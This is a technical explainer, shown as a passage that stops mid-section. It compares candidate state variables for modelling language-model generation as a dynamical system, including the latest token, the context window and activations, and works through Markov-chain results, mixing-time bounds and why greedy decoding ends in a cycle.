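# Choosing the state variable when modelling language models as dynamical systems

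## What is a state, and what happens when a language model writes?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. To write an answer, the computer picks one fragment, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Because each round's output becomes part of the next round's input, text generation is a *dynamical system*, a process in which the condition at one moment and an unchanging rule determine the condition at the next, or at least its probabilities. A swinging pendulum is an older example. The mathematics of dynamical systems was first developed to study the motion of the planets. It has exact terms for motion that settles down, repeats or wanders, and researchers now apply those terms to language models that get stuck in loops or give everyone the same answer.

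All of these terms refer to the *state* of the system, roughly the list of present facts that matter for its future. Physicists agree on that list for a planet, but researchers use several different lists for a language model, and these sometimes lead to different conclusions.

### One generation step

The fragments are *tokens*, usually words or parts of words such as "ing", and a model's *vocabulary* is the fixed list of all the tokens it can handle. GPT-2-small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, writes out its whole computation and gives the sizes. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Newer models have much the same parts, but larger. Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, put a typical vocabulary at around 100,000 tokens.

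The *context window* is the token sequence the model can read when it predicts the next token. It holds the user's prompt and whatever the model has written since, up to K tokens. K is 1,024 for GPT-2-small and can reach about a million in newer models. Once the text is longer than K tokens, the oldest tokens drop out of the window.

One run of the computation, from window to prediction, is called a *forward pass*. GPT-2-small first replaces each token with a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each of the twelve layers then computes an update for every position and adds it to the vector already there. This running sum is called the *residual stream*. All the intermediate numbers in a forward pass are called *activations*.

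A layer has two parts. The first, *attention*, carries information between positions. From the vector at each position it computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the model compares the query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every position j up to and including i, and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

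Here d is the length of a key. Position i then receives the weighted average of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$. The query and key determine how much position j counts for position i, and the value is what j contributes. GPT-2-small makes twelve such comparisons in parallel in every layer, each with vectors of 64 numbers. No position uses information from later ones, so the keys and values of old tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, as long as the window has room. Programs therefore store them in a *key-value cache*, which is itself a candidate for the state, and compute only the newest position. The second part of the layer, a small neural network, processes each position separately.

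After the last layer, only the vector at the newest position counts for the prediction. The model converts it into one score per vocabulary token, the token's *logit* z, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(w)=\frac{\exp(z_w/T)}{\sum_{v}\exp(z_v/T)}$$

The number T is the *temperature*, which the user chooses. Suppose the logit of one token exceeds that of another by 2. At T = 1 the first token is about 7 times as likely as the second. At T = 0.5 it is about 55 times as likely, and at T = 2 less than 3 times. *Sampling* means drawing the next token at random with these probabilities. *Greedy decoding* means always taking the most probable token, so the choice is no longer random. Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that greedy decoding is the limit of sampling as T goes to zero.

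The computer then appends the chosen token. With $s_t$ for the window at step t and $w_{t+1}$ for the new token, Pakniyat writes the whole round as

$$s_{t+1}=\Pi_K(s_t\circ w_{t+1}),$$

where ∘ attaches the token to the end and $\Pi_K$ keeps the last K tokens. This is one *generation step*. The numbers that the model learned in training, its *weights*, do not change while it writes, so the same rule applies at every step.

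Each generation step contains a second sequence of updates, through the model's layers, which can also be treated as time. Farid describes the two sequences as separate clocks, with one tick of the generation clock containing a complete pass through the layers. Pakniyat complains that control engineering papers routinely confuse them. A pass through the layers ends after six to about a hundred updates, each with its own weights. Generation can continue indefinitely under one rule, so questions about where a system ends up in the long run make sense mainly on the generation clock.

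### Why the position of a ball is not a state

In the textbook chapter *System Modeling*, Åström and Murray define a state as a collection of variables that summarises a system's past in order to predict its future. In their example, which comes from Newton, the present positions and velocities of the planets are enough to predict their motion, and a record of their past positions adds nothing. The *state space* is the set of all states a system could be in, which for a pendulum means every combination of angle and speed. A *trajectory* is the path the system takes through that space, such as one swing of the pendulum dying away.

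Consider a photograph of a thrown ball two metres above the ground. Nobody can tell from it whether the ball is rising or falling. Now suppose that a camera takes a picture every tenth of a second. If one ignores the air and rounds gravity to 10 metres per second squared, the heights in metres follow the rule

$$h_{t+1}=2h_t-h_{t-1}-0.1.$$

If the previous picture showed the ball at 1.8 metres, the next will show it at 2.1, but if the previous picture showed it at 2.2 metres, the next will show it at 1.7. The present height is the same in both cases, so the past carries information about the future that the height lacks. Height alone is therefore not a state, but height and velocity together are, because someone who knows both learns nothing more about the future from the earlier pictures.

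The last two heights work as well as height and velocity, since either pair can be calculated from the other. The choice of state variables is not unique, as Chen notes in the lecture slides *Modeling*. The example also shows that when a variable's present value is not enough to determine the next, adding earlier values can fix this. In a *first-order system*, the next value depends only on the present one. For example, next year's balance in a savings account at fixed interest depends only on this year's. In a *higher-order system*, the next value depends on several earlier values, as in Fibonacci's rabbit problem, where each month's count is the sum of the last two. A system of order K needs the last K values. If we treat those K values as a single object, that object evolves as a first-order system.

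This explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe a language model as a higher-order system whose order is the length of the context window. Pakniyat describes generation as a first-order process. Both are right, because the first description counts in tokens and the second in whole windows. (Control engineers also use "order" for the number of state variables, which is a different count, although the ball comes out as second-order on both.)

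A random process has the *Markov property* if the probabilities of what comes next depend only on its current state. Such a process is called a *Markov chain*. In snakes and ladders, for example, a player's current square and the next throw of the dice determine the next square, regardless of how the player got there.

The test for a language model combines these ideas. A variable is a state if knowing the past as well would not improve the prediction of the future. For a variable X and future tokens $w_{t+1}, w_{t+2}, \ldots$ this requires

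$$P(w_{t+1},w_{t+2},\ldots\mid X_t,\ \text{past})=P(w_{t+1},w_{t+2},\ldots\mid X_t),$$

and the same for the later values of X itself. Any input from outside, such as a new message from the user, enters on both sides. The test concerns probabilities, since under sampling even complete knowledge of the model leaves the next token open. It also has to cover the text and not just the variable. A quantity that never changes predicts its own next value perfectly and is useless for predicting what the model will write.

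The test sets no limit on size, and a complete record of everything so far passes it trivially. Chen reserves the word "state" for the smallest set of variables that passes. The looser usage, which allows any set that passes, suits language models better, because a context window can easily contain tokens that don't affect what follows, and finding the smallest sufficient variable is much harder than finding a sufficient one.

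### Where trajectories end up

A *fixed point* is a state that the rule maps to itself, like a pendulum hanging still. A *limit cycle* is a closed path that the system repeats, like the steady swing of a wound clock's pendulum.

An *attractor* is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay in. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble that loses speed to friction. The *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system ends up in the attractor. MathWorld's *Attractor* adds that an attractor must not split into smaller ones with separate basins. *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) defines the basin precisely for a system that moves in steps. A starting state belongs to the basin if, however narrow a margin one draws around the attractor, the trajectory eventually stays within that margin.

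Mathematicians define "attractor" in more than one way. Milnor's definition requires that a starting point picked at random has a positive chance of approaching the attractor, and that no smaller closed set attracts essentially the same starting points. Not all nearby states have to approach it. Under any of these definitions, the claim that a language model "has an attractor" depends on a state space and some notion of which states are close together. There is an obvious way to measure the distance between two activation vectors, but not between two passages of text.

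A *metastable set* is a set of states that a random process stays in for a long time but eventually leaves. A marble on a gently shaken tray, for example, may sit in one dent for a long while before hopping to another. Sampling acts like the shaking, so an attractor under greedy decoding may be only metastable at a higher temperature.

### Four candidates

The simplest candidate for the state is the latest token, with the earlier tokens serving as a memory outside the state. Researchers disputed this proposal in 2023.

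The second is the context window, which Pakniyat uses. Farid uses a variant in which the text grows without limit and nothing drops out.

The third choice of state is the model's activations, or some part of them. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) gives an update rule for the hidden vectors of the whole window, but analyses only the trajectory of the newest token's vector. *How to Tame Your LLM* (2025) uses a more abstract version, replacing the network with a point in a continuous space whose position determines the next token's probabilities as it moves.

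The last candidate is a summary much smaller than any of these, such as a topic label. In one experiment from *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025), a model receives a word and must produce another that meets a fixed condition. The state space is the set of permitted words and excludes the tokens the model generates along the way.

Åström and Murray write in *System Modeling* that one system may have several models, and that the right one depends on the question. For a language model, the choice of state can change whether the system counts as having reached a fixed point. Suppose a model has begun to repeat "ha" without end, and "ha" is a single token. If the state is the latest token, the system has reached a fixed point. If the state is the context window, it reaches one only when "ha" fills the window. If the state is the entire text so far, it never reaches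 one, because the text keeps growing. Farid accepts this last consequence and treats statements about loops and attractors as statements about recent tokens only.

The example is a *repetition loop*, which is one of two meanings of "mode collapse". The other is *loss of variety*, in which many separate runs produce similar outputs. A repetition loop occurs within a single trajectory, while loss of variety concerns where many trajectories end up. Loss of variety is visible only in a state space where differently worded versions of the same answer are close together.

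A user can steer a model by rewriting the prompt, and an engineer can steer it by adding a vector to the residual stream during the forward pass. Either intervention could count as changing the system's state or as changing the rule that updates the state, depending on which variables the state includes.

In a long run, a token that has dropped out of the window can still affect later text if a record of it remains elsewhere, for instance in a file that the model saved and can reopen. Two runs with identical windows but different files may then continue differently, so by the test above the window alone is no longer a state.

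## Can the latest token be the state, with earlier tokens as memory?

In January 2023 Jan Hendrik Kirchner published a forum post on "semiotic physics", a proposal to study the text of a language model as physicists study matter, by looking for regularities in how it unfolds. The post uses terms from dynamical systems in an unusual way, calling a single token a state and a sequence of tokens a trajectory. The follow-up *a note on semiotic physics*, by the pseudonymous metasemi, describes tokens as the "elementary particles" of this physics.

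Three operations produce the text. With $\mathcal T$ for the vocabulary, $\mathcal T^*$ for the set of all finite token sequences and $\Delta(\mathcal T)$ for the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary, they are

$$\theta:\mathcal T^*\to\Delta(\mathcal T),\qquad \phi:\mathcal T^*\to\mathcal T,\qquad \psi(s)=s\,\phi(s).$$

The transition rule θ gives the probabilities, the sampling procedure φ picks a token and the evolution operator ψ appends it, so these are other names for the parts of a generation step.

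Several readers objected to the first definition. One wanted the state to be the whole sequence, so that a trajectory would be a list of sequences, each one token longer than the last. Another preferred all the tokens in the window. A third agreed that the token could be called the state, but warned that the transition probabilities would then lack the Markov property and the mathematics would become very hard. Kirchner replied that Michael Oesterle and metasemi had made the same argument before the post came out, but that keeping the token as the state made the mathematics cleaner and fitted Kirchner's geometric intuitions. In the note, metasemi writes that the growing text "preserves information and therefore constitutes state, like the tape of a Turing machine" (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape). Kirchner revised the post that February to repair two faulty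 propositions, but did not change the definition of the state.

### The analogy with mechanics

Kirchner's intuition came from differential equations, where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of x and $\ddot x$ is the rate of change of that rate. In a first-order system, $0=F(x,\dot x)$, the state is x. In a second-order system, $0=F(x,\dot x,\ddot x)$, Kirchner held that the state is still just x, although what happens next also depends on the "direction from which we entered it". In discrete time, the previous state provides that direction. By analogy, the latest token would be the state of a language model, and the earlier tokens would record how the model got there. Kirchner offered to concede if anyone could rebut the argument.

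Standard mechanics defuses it. To study a second-order equation, one gives the velocity a name of its own, $v=\dot x$, and replaces the single equation with two:

$$\dot x=v,\qquad 0=F(x,v,\dot v).$$

The pair (x, v) now evolves as a first-order system, and that pair is the state. Position alone is not, as the photograph of the thrown ball showed. The "direction from which we entered it" is the velocity, which Kirchner's definition leaves out of the state. Physicists call position without velocity the *configuration*, a term that would suit the latest token much better than "state".

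To complete its state, a ball needs one number besides its position for each direction of motion, its velocity, while a token in a process of order K may need K − 1 earlier tokens. We can't compress those tokens into a velocity by taking differences, because subtracting "cat" from "dog" has no meaning, so we have to keep the tokens themselves.

Kirchner's own definitions also suggest that the state is the whole sequence, which is what the transition rule θ takes as input. If the latest token were a state in the strict sense, a rule from $\mathcal T$ to $\Delta(\mathcal T)$ would be enough, and for GPT-2 a table with 50,257 rows could replace the network. In a footnote, Kirchner puts the number of possible states of GPT-2 at about $10^{4814}$, which is 50,257 to the power 1,024, the number of full context windows. In another footnote, Kirchner calls the transition rule Markovian by definition,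 which is true only if the states are sequences rather than single tokens.

In an experiment described in the same post, Kirchner had ada, an early OpenAI model, write a series of coin flips by allowing it only the tokens 0 and 1. Once the model had produced the same token four or five times in a row, it kept predicting that token with high probability. The latest token alone therefore did not determine ada's predictions, since they differed after a single 0 and after five in a row.

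Whether the latest token is enough depends on the process, as one commenter showed with two examples. It is enough for a series of real coin tosses, which strictly require no token at all, but not for the digits of π, since 4 follows the first 1 in 3.1415 and 5 follows the second. The same commenter objected that text only renders a hidden state, a separate problem that comes up below in the discussion of short summaries.

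The choice of state affects what one can calculate. Kirchner defines the total probability of getting from token a to token b in B steps as the sum of the probabilities of all the routes between them. This gives a single number if a is the first token of the text, but if a appears later, the probability also depends on the tokens before it. In a Markov chain with a fixed rule, the probability is the same wherever the chain has been. Mathematicians multiply such probabilities together to work out where a chain ends up, and this method fails if the supposed states don't determine the probabilities by themselves.

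### Turning K tokens into one state

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, spells out the standard repair. A model with a window of K tokens satisfies

$$P(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\ldots,w_t)=P(w_{t+1}\mid w_{t-K+1},\ldots,w_t),$$

so the tokens form a process of order K, and the latest token alone does not have the Markov property. Now take the last K tokens together as one block, $Y_t=(w_{t-K+1},\ldots,w_t)$. When the model adds a token v, the oldest token of the block drops out and the others move up one place. From a block $y=(y_1,\ldots,y_K)$ the probability of reaching a block y′ is therefore

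$$P(Y_{t+1}=y'\mid Y_t=y)=\begin{cases}P(v\mid y) & \text{if } y'=(y_2,\ldots,y_K,v),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The right-hand side depends only on the present block, so the blocks form a Markov chain. Most moves in this chain are impossible. With K = 3, the block "the cat sat" can lead to "cat sat on" or "cat sat down" but never to "dogs bark loudly". Each block has at most one successor for each token in the vocabulary, which is a tiny fraction of all possible blocks.

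*Transformers as Markov processes*, a blog post for philosophers, compares the two descriptions and treats strings of tokens as a more natural state than single tokens. It also allows strings shorter than K, to cover the start of a text, before the window is full.

One objection to this conversion is that it is too easy. In the comments on *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* (2023), by ryan_greenblatt, Charlie Steiner suggested treating the text as the state and learning the rules by which it changes. ryan_greenblatt replied that this gains nothing, because any random process becomes a Markov chain if its entire history counts as the state. Markov chains are interesting because their future depends only on the present state, but here that state includes the past. Another commenter, LawrenceC, pointed out that only the last 4,000 tokens or so count, but still found the result uninteresting.

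The complaint is fair when the state is the whole text. It is weaker when the state is a window of the last K tokens, because the window leaves out everything older. A fixed window also makes the number of states finite, which is enough to prove theorems about the chain's long-run behaviour. But we learn nothing new about the model by converting the token process into a block chain, because both give every text the same probability.

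### A two-token example

A toy language shows how much information is lost by keeping only the latest token. It has two tokens, 0 and 1, and the next token depends on the previous two. With the newer token written on the right, the chance of a 1 is 0.1 after 00, 0.9 after 01, and 0.5 after either 10 or 11.

There are four blocks. Write $f_{00}$ for the share of the time that the process spends in block 00 over a long run, and so on for the others. These shares have to balance, since the process enters each block as often as it leaves it:

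$$\begin{aligned}
f_{00}&=0.9f_{00}+0.5f_{10}, & f_{01}&=0.1f_{00}+0.5f_{10},\\
f_{10}&=0.1f_{01}+0.5f_{11}, & f_{11}&=0.9f_{01}+0.5f_{11}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first equation gives $f_{10}=0.2f_{00}$. Putting this into the second gives $f_{01}=0.2f_{00}$, and the last then gives $f_{11}=0.36f_{00}$. The four shares add up to one, so $f_{00}=1/1.76$, or about 0.568.

Now suppose a second model sees only the latest token. After a 0, the best it can do is to average over the two blocks that end in 0, in proportion to how often they occur:

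$$P(1\mid 0)=\frac{0.568\times0.1+0.114\times0.5}{0.568+0.114}\approx0.167.$$

The same calculation after a 1 gives 0.643.

| Last two tokens | Share of the time | True chance of a 1 next | Chance given the latest token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.568 | 0.1 | 0.167 |
| 01 | 0.114 | 0.9 | 0.643 |
| 10 | 0.114 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 11 | 0.205 | 0.5 | 0.643 |

The last-token model is wrong in every row. After a 0, it gives a chance of 0.167, but the true chance is either 0.1 or 0.5, depending on the earlier token that the model omits. More data would not help, because the error comes from omitting that token.

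The last-token model does, however, reproduce the frequency of every token and of every pair of consecutive tokens. In a long text that it generates, 1s make up 31.8 per cent of the tokens, as in the original. But its runs of 0s are too short. After 00, the true process produces nine more 0s on average before the next 1, and the last-token model produces five. The chance of at least ten more 0s is 35 per cent in the true process and 16 per cent in the model. Someone who used the last-token model to study repetition loops would therefore badly underestimate how long the loops last.

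### Measuring memory

Tokens are still the natural thing to observe, and anyone with access to a model can record them. A modeller can ask how many earlier tokens must be added to the latest one before the prediction stops improving, instead of declaring the latest token to be the state.

*Conditional entropy* measures this. It is the average uncertainty about the next token, in bits, given the last n tokens. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. In the toy language, the conditional entropy is 0.902 bits with no context, 0.742 with one token and 0.638 with two, and it stays at 0.638 however many more tokens are added. The order of the process is the smallest n after which more context doesn't reduce the entropy, which here is two.

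The *correlation length* is the distance over which tokens remain statistically related, and it can be much longer than the memory of the process. A first-order process that repeats its latest token 99 times out of 100 and switches otherwise has a memory of one token, but the correlation between its tokens takes about 34 steps to fall by half, because each token influences the next. A long correlation length in a text therefore does not prove that the model draws directly on distant tokens. A model with too short a memory can also distort correlations. In the toy language, tokens three steps apart have a correlation of 0.27, but in text from the last-token model it is only 0.11.

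The oldest use of the token view is the *n-gram model*, which *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) defines as a model that predicts each token from the previous n − 1 tokens only:

$$P(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\ldots,w_t)\approx P(w_{t+1}\mid w_{t-n+2},\ldots,w_t).$$

With n = 2 this is a *bigram* model, the last-token model of the example. One builds it by counting how often each token follows each context in a large body of text. But the number of contexts grows exponentially with n, as *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) points out. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are 50,257 contexts of one token, about 2.5 billion of two tokens and more than 100 trillion of three, so almost none of the longer ones occur in any training text.

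Even so, n-grams account for a good part of what language models do. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites several earlier studies that found that the probabilities from neural language models correlate highly with n-gram probabilities, especially early in training. It also reports Nguyen's 2024 finding that rules built from n-grams in the training text can pick the same top token as the model in up to 68 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset and on how one chooses the rule. But the procedure chooses a rule separately for each token, so it doesn't yield one short-memory model that could stand in for the original.

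The bigram part can also be located in the network's weights. *Bigram Subnetworks* found small sets of weights in transformers that are both necessary and sufficient for bigram predictions, and that matter for the performance of the whole model. The last-token model is thus one component of the transformer, and the rest of the network adds what that model lacks.

### How much distant text changes predictions

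Estimates of how much context is useful have grown with the models. *Beyond the Utterance* (2026), a study of speech recognition, collects several. Long short-term memory networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, benefited from about 200 previous tokens and were insensitive to word order beyond the nearest 50. Early transformers gained nothing beyond 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. For larger models trained on internet-scale text, the improvement starts to level off at around 10,000 tokens, and Code Llama, a model for programming, kept improving up to 100,000. Each estimate applies to a particular model and kind of text, so it is not an upper limit for either in general.

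Measuring memory on a model's training text overestimates how much earlier tokens improve prediction. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) trained a model with contexts of different lengths on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and held back a tenth of the tokens for testing. Longer contexts improved prediction substantially, but they also widened the gap between the model's results on the training text and on the held-back text.

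*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) measured how deleting one earlier sentence at a time affected the prediction of a later passage. About 90 per cent of nearby sentences helped. Beyond 500 tokens the share was 55 to 60 per cent, and it declined gradually, with no distance at which the past stopped mattering. The second figure should be compared with a baseline of about 50 per cent, because about half of all deletions would appear to do harm even if distant sentences had no effect except noise. When the researchers shuffled or reversed the sentences, changes in order mattered mostly within about 100 tokens, while content continued to matter much further back. This resembles the older finding about word order, and it suggests that one could replace the distant past with something simpler than an exact list of tokens.

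Another approach measures how little context a model needs. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) defines the *minimal context length* as the smallest number of recent tokens from which the model still ranks the actual next token first, with a probability at least 0.2 higher than the runner-up's. The definition applies only where the model succeeds with the full context.

However, the tokens in a short minimal context need not form a state, as the toy language shows. With both tokens visible, only a 0 after 00 and a 1 after 01 count as correct and confident. In both cases, the latest token alone predicts the right answer by a sufficient margin (0.833 to 0.167 and 0.643 to 0.357). The minimal context length is therefore 1 wherever it applies, although the process has order 2. The measure depends only on the top choice, but a state must preserve all the probabilities, including those of the less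 likely tokens that sampling will sometimes pick.

Averages over all tokens can also hide larger improvements on tokens that are sensitive to distant context. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (2026) presents CST, a method for improving recurrent models, which carry a running memory from token to token. The researchers scored predictions by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so an improvement of 0.01 means roughly a 1 per cent higher probability. The average improvement over all tokens was only 0.007. On one dataset, with contexts of 32,000 tokens, the improvement on tokens sensitive to distant context was 0.024, 3.5 times the improvement over all tokens in that setting.

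That larger gain could have come from better use of nearby text, so the researchers tested the models again with the distant context removed. The improvement on the same tokens fell to 0.009, which leaves about 0.015 attributable to better use of distant context. A similar check on a second dataset, of government reports, was inconclusive. The experiment shows that the benefit is concentrated on particular tokens, but it compares two ways of building a model and doesn't measure everything that distant text contributes.

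Those few tokens matter more than the average for the choice of state. Suppose a contract names the buyer on its first page and again forty pages later. Without the first page, a model might give the correct name a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.9. If this happens to one token in a thousand and the rest are unaffected, the average score worsens by only 0.007. But if the same model is writing the contract, it will probably insert the wrong buyer, and later clauses will build on the mistake.

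## What can be proved if the whole context window is the state?

If the whole context window is the state, the state includes the buyer's name for as long as the first page of the contract stays in the window. With this choice of state, several theorems about finite-state Markov chains apply to language models without approximation.

### The window chain

The blocks in the previous section were all K tokens long. A real run usually starts from a much shorter prompt, so the states of the *window chain* are all sequences of one to K tokens.

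Nardo (2023), in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, complained that people who experiment with prompts forget that a full window loses its oldest token at every step. Nardo's explanation was that every model deletes tokens in the same way. This deletion keeps the number of states finite. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2025, first released October 2024) gave the chain a fuller mathematical treatment in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*.

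V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The *transition matrix* Q has one row and one column for each window. As with the blocks, the entry Q(s, s′) is the model's probability for the token that turns s into s′, or zero if no token does.

With a vocabulary of V tokens and windows of up to K tokens, there are $V+V^2+\dots+V^K=V(V^K-1)/(V-1)$ possible windows, each with at most V successors. For V = 2 and K = 3, there are 14 windows, so the transition matrix has 196 entries, of which at most 28 are positive. For GPT-3, whose window holds 2,048 tokens, Nardo counts about $10^{9628}$ full windows. Nobody could store a matrix that large, but anyone with access to the model can compute a single row with one forward pass.

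Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the probabilities over several steps, so $Q^n(s,s')$ is the chance of being in s′ after n steps from s. The case n = K is especially simple. To get from one full window x to another full window y in K steps, the model has to write the tokens of y in order, and there is no other route:

$$Q^K(x,y)=\prod_{i=1}^{K}P(y_i\mid x_i,\ldots,x_K,y_1,\ldots,y_{i-1}).$$

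All of this assumes that the program computes each prediction only from the text in the window. This assumption fails if the program keeps cached activations that were influenced by tokens no longer in the window.

### One long-run distribution

A *stationary distribution* π gives each window a probability such that one more generation step leaves all the probabilities unchanged, that is, πQ = π. The four shares in the previous section's two-token example form one such distribution.

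Every chain with finitely many states has at least one stationary distribution, as both Nardo and Pakniyat note. Zekri and colleagues prove that the window chain has exactly one if the model samples from its full distribution at a temperature above zero. The exponentials in the probability formula are then all positive, so every token has some chance of coming next.

A window of fewer than K tokens can't recur, because the text only gets longer until the window is full. Such windows are *transient* states, and the stationary distribution gives them probability zero. Every full window can reach every other, since the product above is never zero. A window of K identical tokens can also follow itself, which rules out periodic behaviour, such as visiting some windows only at even steps. By a standard theorem, a chain with these properties has a single stationary distribution and approaches it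 from every starting point, so the prompt makes no difference in the very long run.

Zekri and colleagues also give a bound on how fast this happens. For n ≥ K,

$$\left|Q^n(s,s')-\pi(s')\right|\le(1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K\rfloor-1},$$

where ε is the smallest entry of $Q^K$ between full windows and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. To see where this comes from, fix a target window and compare the chances of being there after n steps from every possible full starting window. After K more steps, the chance from any start is a weighted average of the old chances, and each old chance has a weight of at least ε. The highest chance therefore falls by at least ε times the gap between highest and lowest, and the lowest rises by at least the same amount. The gap shrinks to at most 1 − 2ε of its size with every K tokens. The −1 in the exponent allows for the first K steps, in which a short prompt grows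 into a full window.

Zekri and colleagues add that reaching the stationary distribution should send the model into a deterministic loop. This doesn't follow from the theorem. At the stationary distribution, the probability of each possible window stops changing, but the text can keep varying. For example, a model that chooses each token by tossing a fair coin reaches its stationary distribution as soon as the tosses fill the window, and it never settles into a loop.

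### A model with fourteen states

Zekri and colleagues worked out the whole transition matrix for a very small model whose tokens are 0 and 1 and whose window holds up to three tokens. They trained a small GPT-like network on a sequence of 40 digits, in which the next digit is 0 if the last three add up to an even number and 1 otherwise. Then they recorded the network's probabilities for all 14 possible windows and measured how long the chain took to reach its stationary distribution.

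| Temperature | Steps to reach the stationary distribution |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | not reached after 1,000,000 |
| 1 | about 300 |
| 2 | about 30 |

The training rule helps explain these times. If a chain follows the rule without error, the eight full windows split into four separate loops. The windows 000 and 111 each repeat, 010 and 101 alternate, and the other four cycle in the order 001, 011, 110, 100. The chain stays in whichever loop it starts in, so it has no unique stationary distribution. The trained network moves between loops only when it breaks the rule, and the temperature determines how often that happens.

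Suppose that at temperature 1 the network breaks the rule once in 100 steps, whatever the window contains. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 raises the odds of an error to the fifth power, so errors happen about once in 10 billion steps. At temperature 2 they happen about once in 11 steps, nine times as often as at temperature 1. These assumed figures fit the measured times well, but they also show that the bound is loose. The least likely transition over three steps takes three errors in a row, so ε is $0.01^3$, or $10^{-6}$. The bound then falls to 0.01 only after about 7 million steps, while the real network took about 300.

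### The bound for a real model

For larger models the bound becomes useless. Each row of $Q^K$ sums to one over $V^K$ full windows, so its smallest entry cannot exceed $V^{-K}$. For GPT-2, $V^{-K}$ is about $10^{-4814}$, so the bound reaches 0.01 only after about $10^{4814}$ windows of text. Even then the guarantee would be weak, because it applies to one window at a time and nearly every window has a probability far below 0.01.

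Zekri and colleagues plotted the bound for the toy network and three large language models to compare how fast they converge, setting ε to $10^{-6}$. That value is possible for the toy network, but not for a model with a vocabulary of more than a thousand tokens and a context window of at least two tokens. The curves for the large models therefore don't describe any model of that size. A February 2025 revision of the paper kept both the bound and the value of ε.

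The bound can greatly overestimate convergence time, so it doesn't show that real models take $10^{4814}$ windows to converge. For example, a model that ignores its window and picks every token with equal probability has an ε of exactly $V^{-K}$, the largest value possible, and no trace of the prompt is left after K steps. The bound is still as weak for this model as for any other of the same size, because it depends only on the chain's least likely transition.

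A sharper textbook bound adds up, over all target windows, the smallest chance of reaching each one:

$$\delta=\sum_{s'}\min_{s}Q^K(s,s').$$

δ is the amount of probability that all starting windows have in common after K steps, and 1 − δ replaces 1 − 2ε in the bound. For the model that ignores its window, δ is 1 and the bound gives the right answer. But computing δ for GPT-2 would require minimizing over $10^{4814}$ starting windows, so the sharper bound doesn't help in practice either.

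Assumptions about how strongly tokens affect one another can lead to more informative results, at least for a different chain. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studies models that fill in a missing token from the text on both sides. The chain takes a text of n tokens and repeatedly blanks out one token and draws a replacement. If each token has only a limited influence on the others and the temperature is high, the chain approaches its stationary distribution within a number of steps proportional to n log n. At low temperatures, if the model's preferences are clear enough at every position, the chain takes exponentially long to leave a group of related texts. In experiments, mixing changed sharply between fast and slow as temperature and text length varied. These results don't carry over to ordinary generation, which can't revise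 tokens it has already written, but they show that a useful bound needs some information about the model's probabilities beyond the fact that they are positive.

### Why greedy decoding must end in a cycle

At temperature zero (greedy decoding), the theorem about a unique distribution no longer applies, because all tokens but one have probability zero. Pakniyat proves that in this case the windows eventually repeat in a cycle, whatever the prompt.

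For the proof, let N be the number of possible windows. After N generation steps the model has passed through N + 1 windows, counting the prompt, so by the *pigeonhole principle* at least one window has occurred twice, say at step a and again at a later step b. Under greedy decoding each window has only one possible successor, so the windows at steps a + 1 and b + 1 are also the same, as are those at a + 2 and b + 2, and so on. From step a onwards, the windows therefore repeat every b − a steps.

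The argument needs fixed weights, no outside input and a rule that always settles ties between equally probable tokens the same way. In practice, greedy decoding is often not deterministic. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* describes how models set to temperature zero can give different outputs for identical inputs. One cause is that computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can slightly change a logit. Another is the number of requests the computer processes together. If two tokens are nearly tied, a small change can decide which one the model picks, so the same window may have different successors on different runs.

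Pakniyat takes the result to show that repetitive looping is a direct consequence of deterministic rules on a finite state space. Such rules do guarantee an eventual cycle, but they don't explain the short loops that users notice. The theorem allows a cycle of up to N steps, so a greedy model could write a very long text before repeating itself. For example, with two tokens and a window of three, repeating the text 00010111 produces all eight full windows before any of them recurs.

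It also does not determine which cycle the model will enter. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026), a mathematical study of models that learn from one another's output, counts 19 possible cycles for a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, and more than a million for a vocabulary of ten and a window of one.

For GPT-2, the theorem also takes effect only once repeated text fills all 1,024 places in the window, as "ha" did in the earlier example. If the model starts to repeat a sentence after 200 tokens, a reader sees the loop at once. The explanation for this early repetition has to come from the model's learned probabilities, which the pigeonhole argument doesn't use.

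### Sampling rules and stopping

Many programs sample from only part of the distribution. *Top-k sampling* keeps the k most probable tokens and gives the rest zero probability. *Top-p sampling*, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p. Both methods give some tokens zero probability, so the proof that all full windows can reach one another fails.

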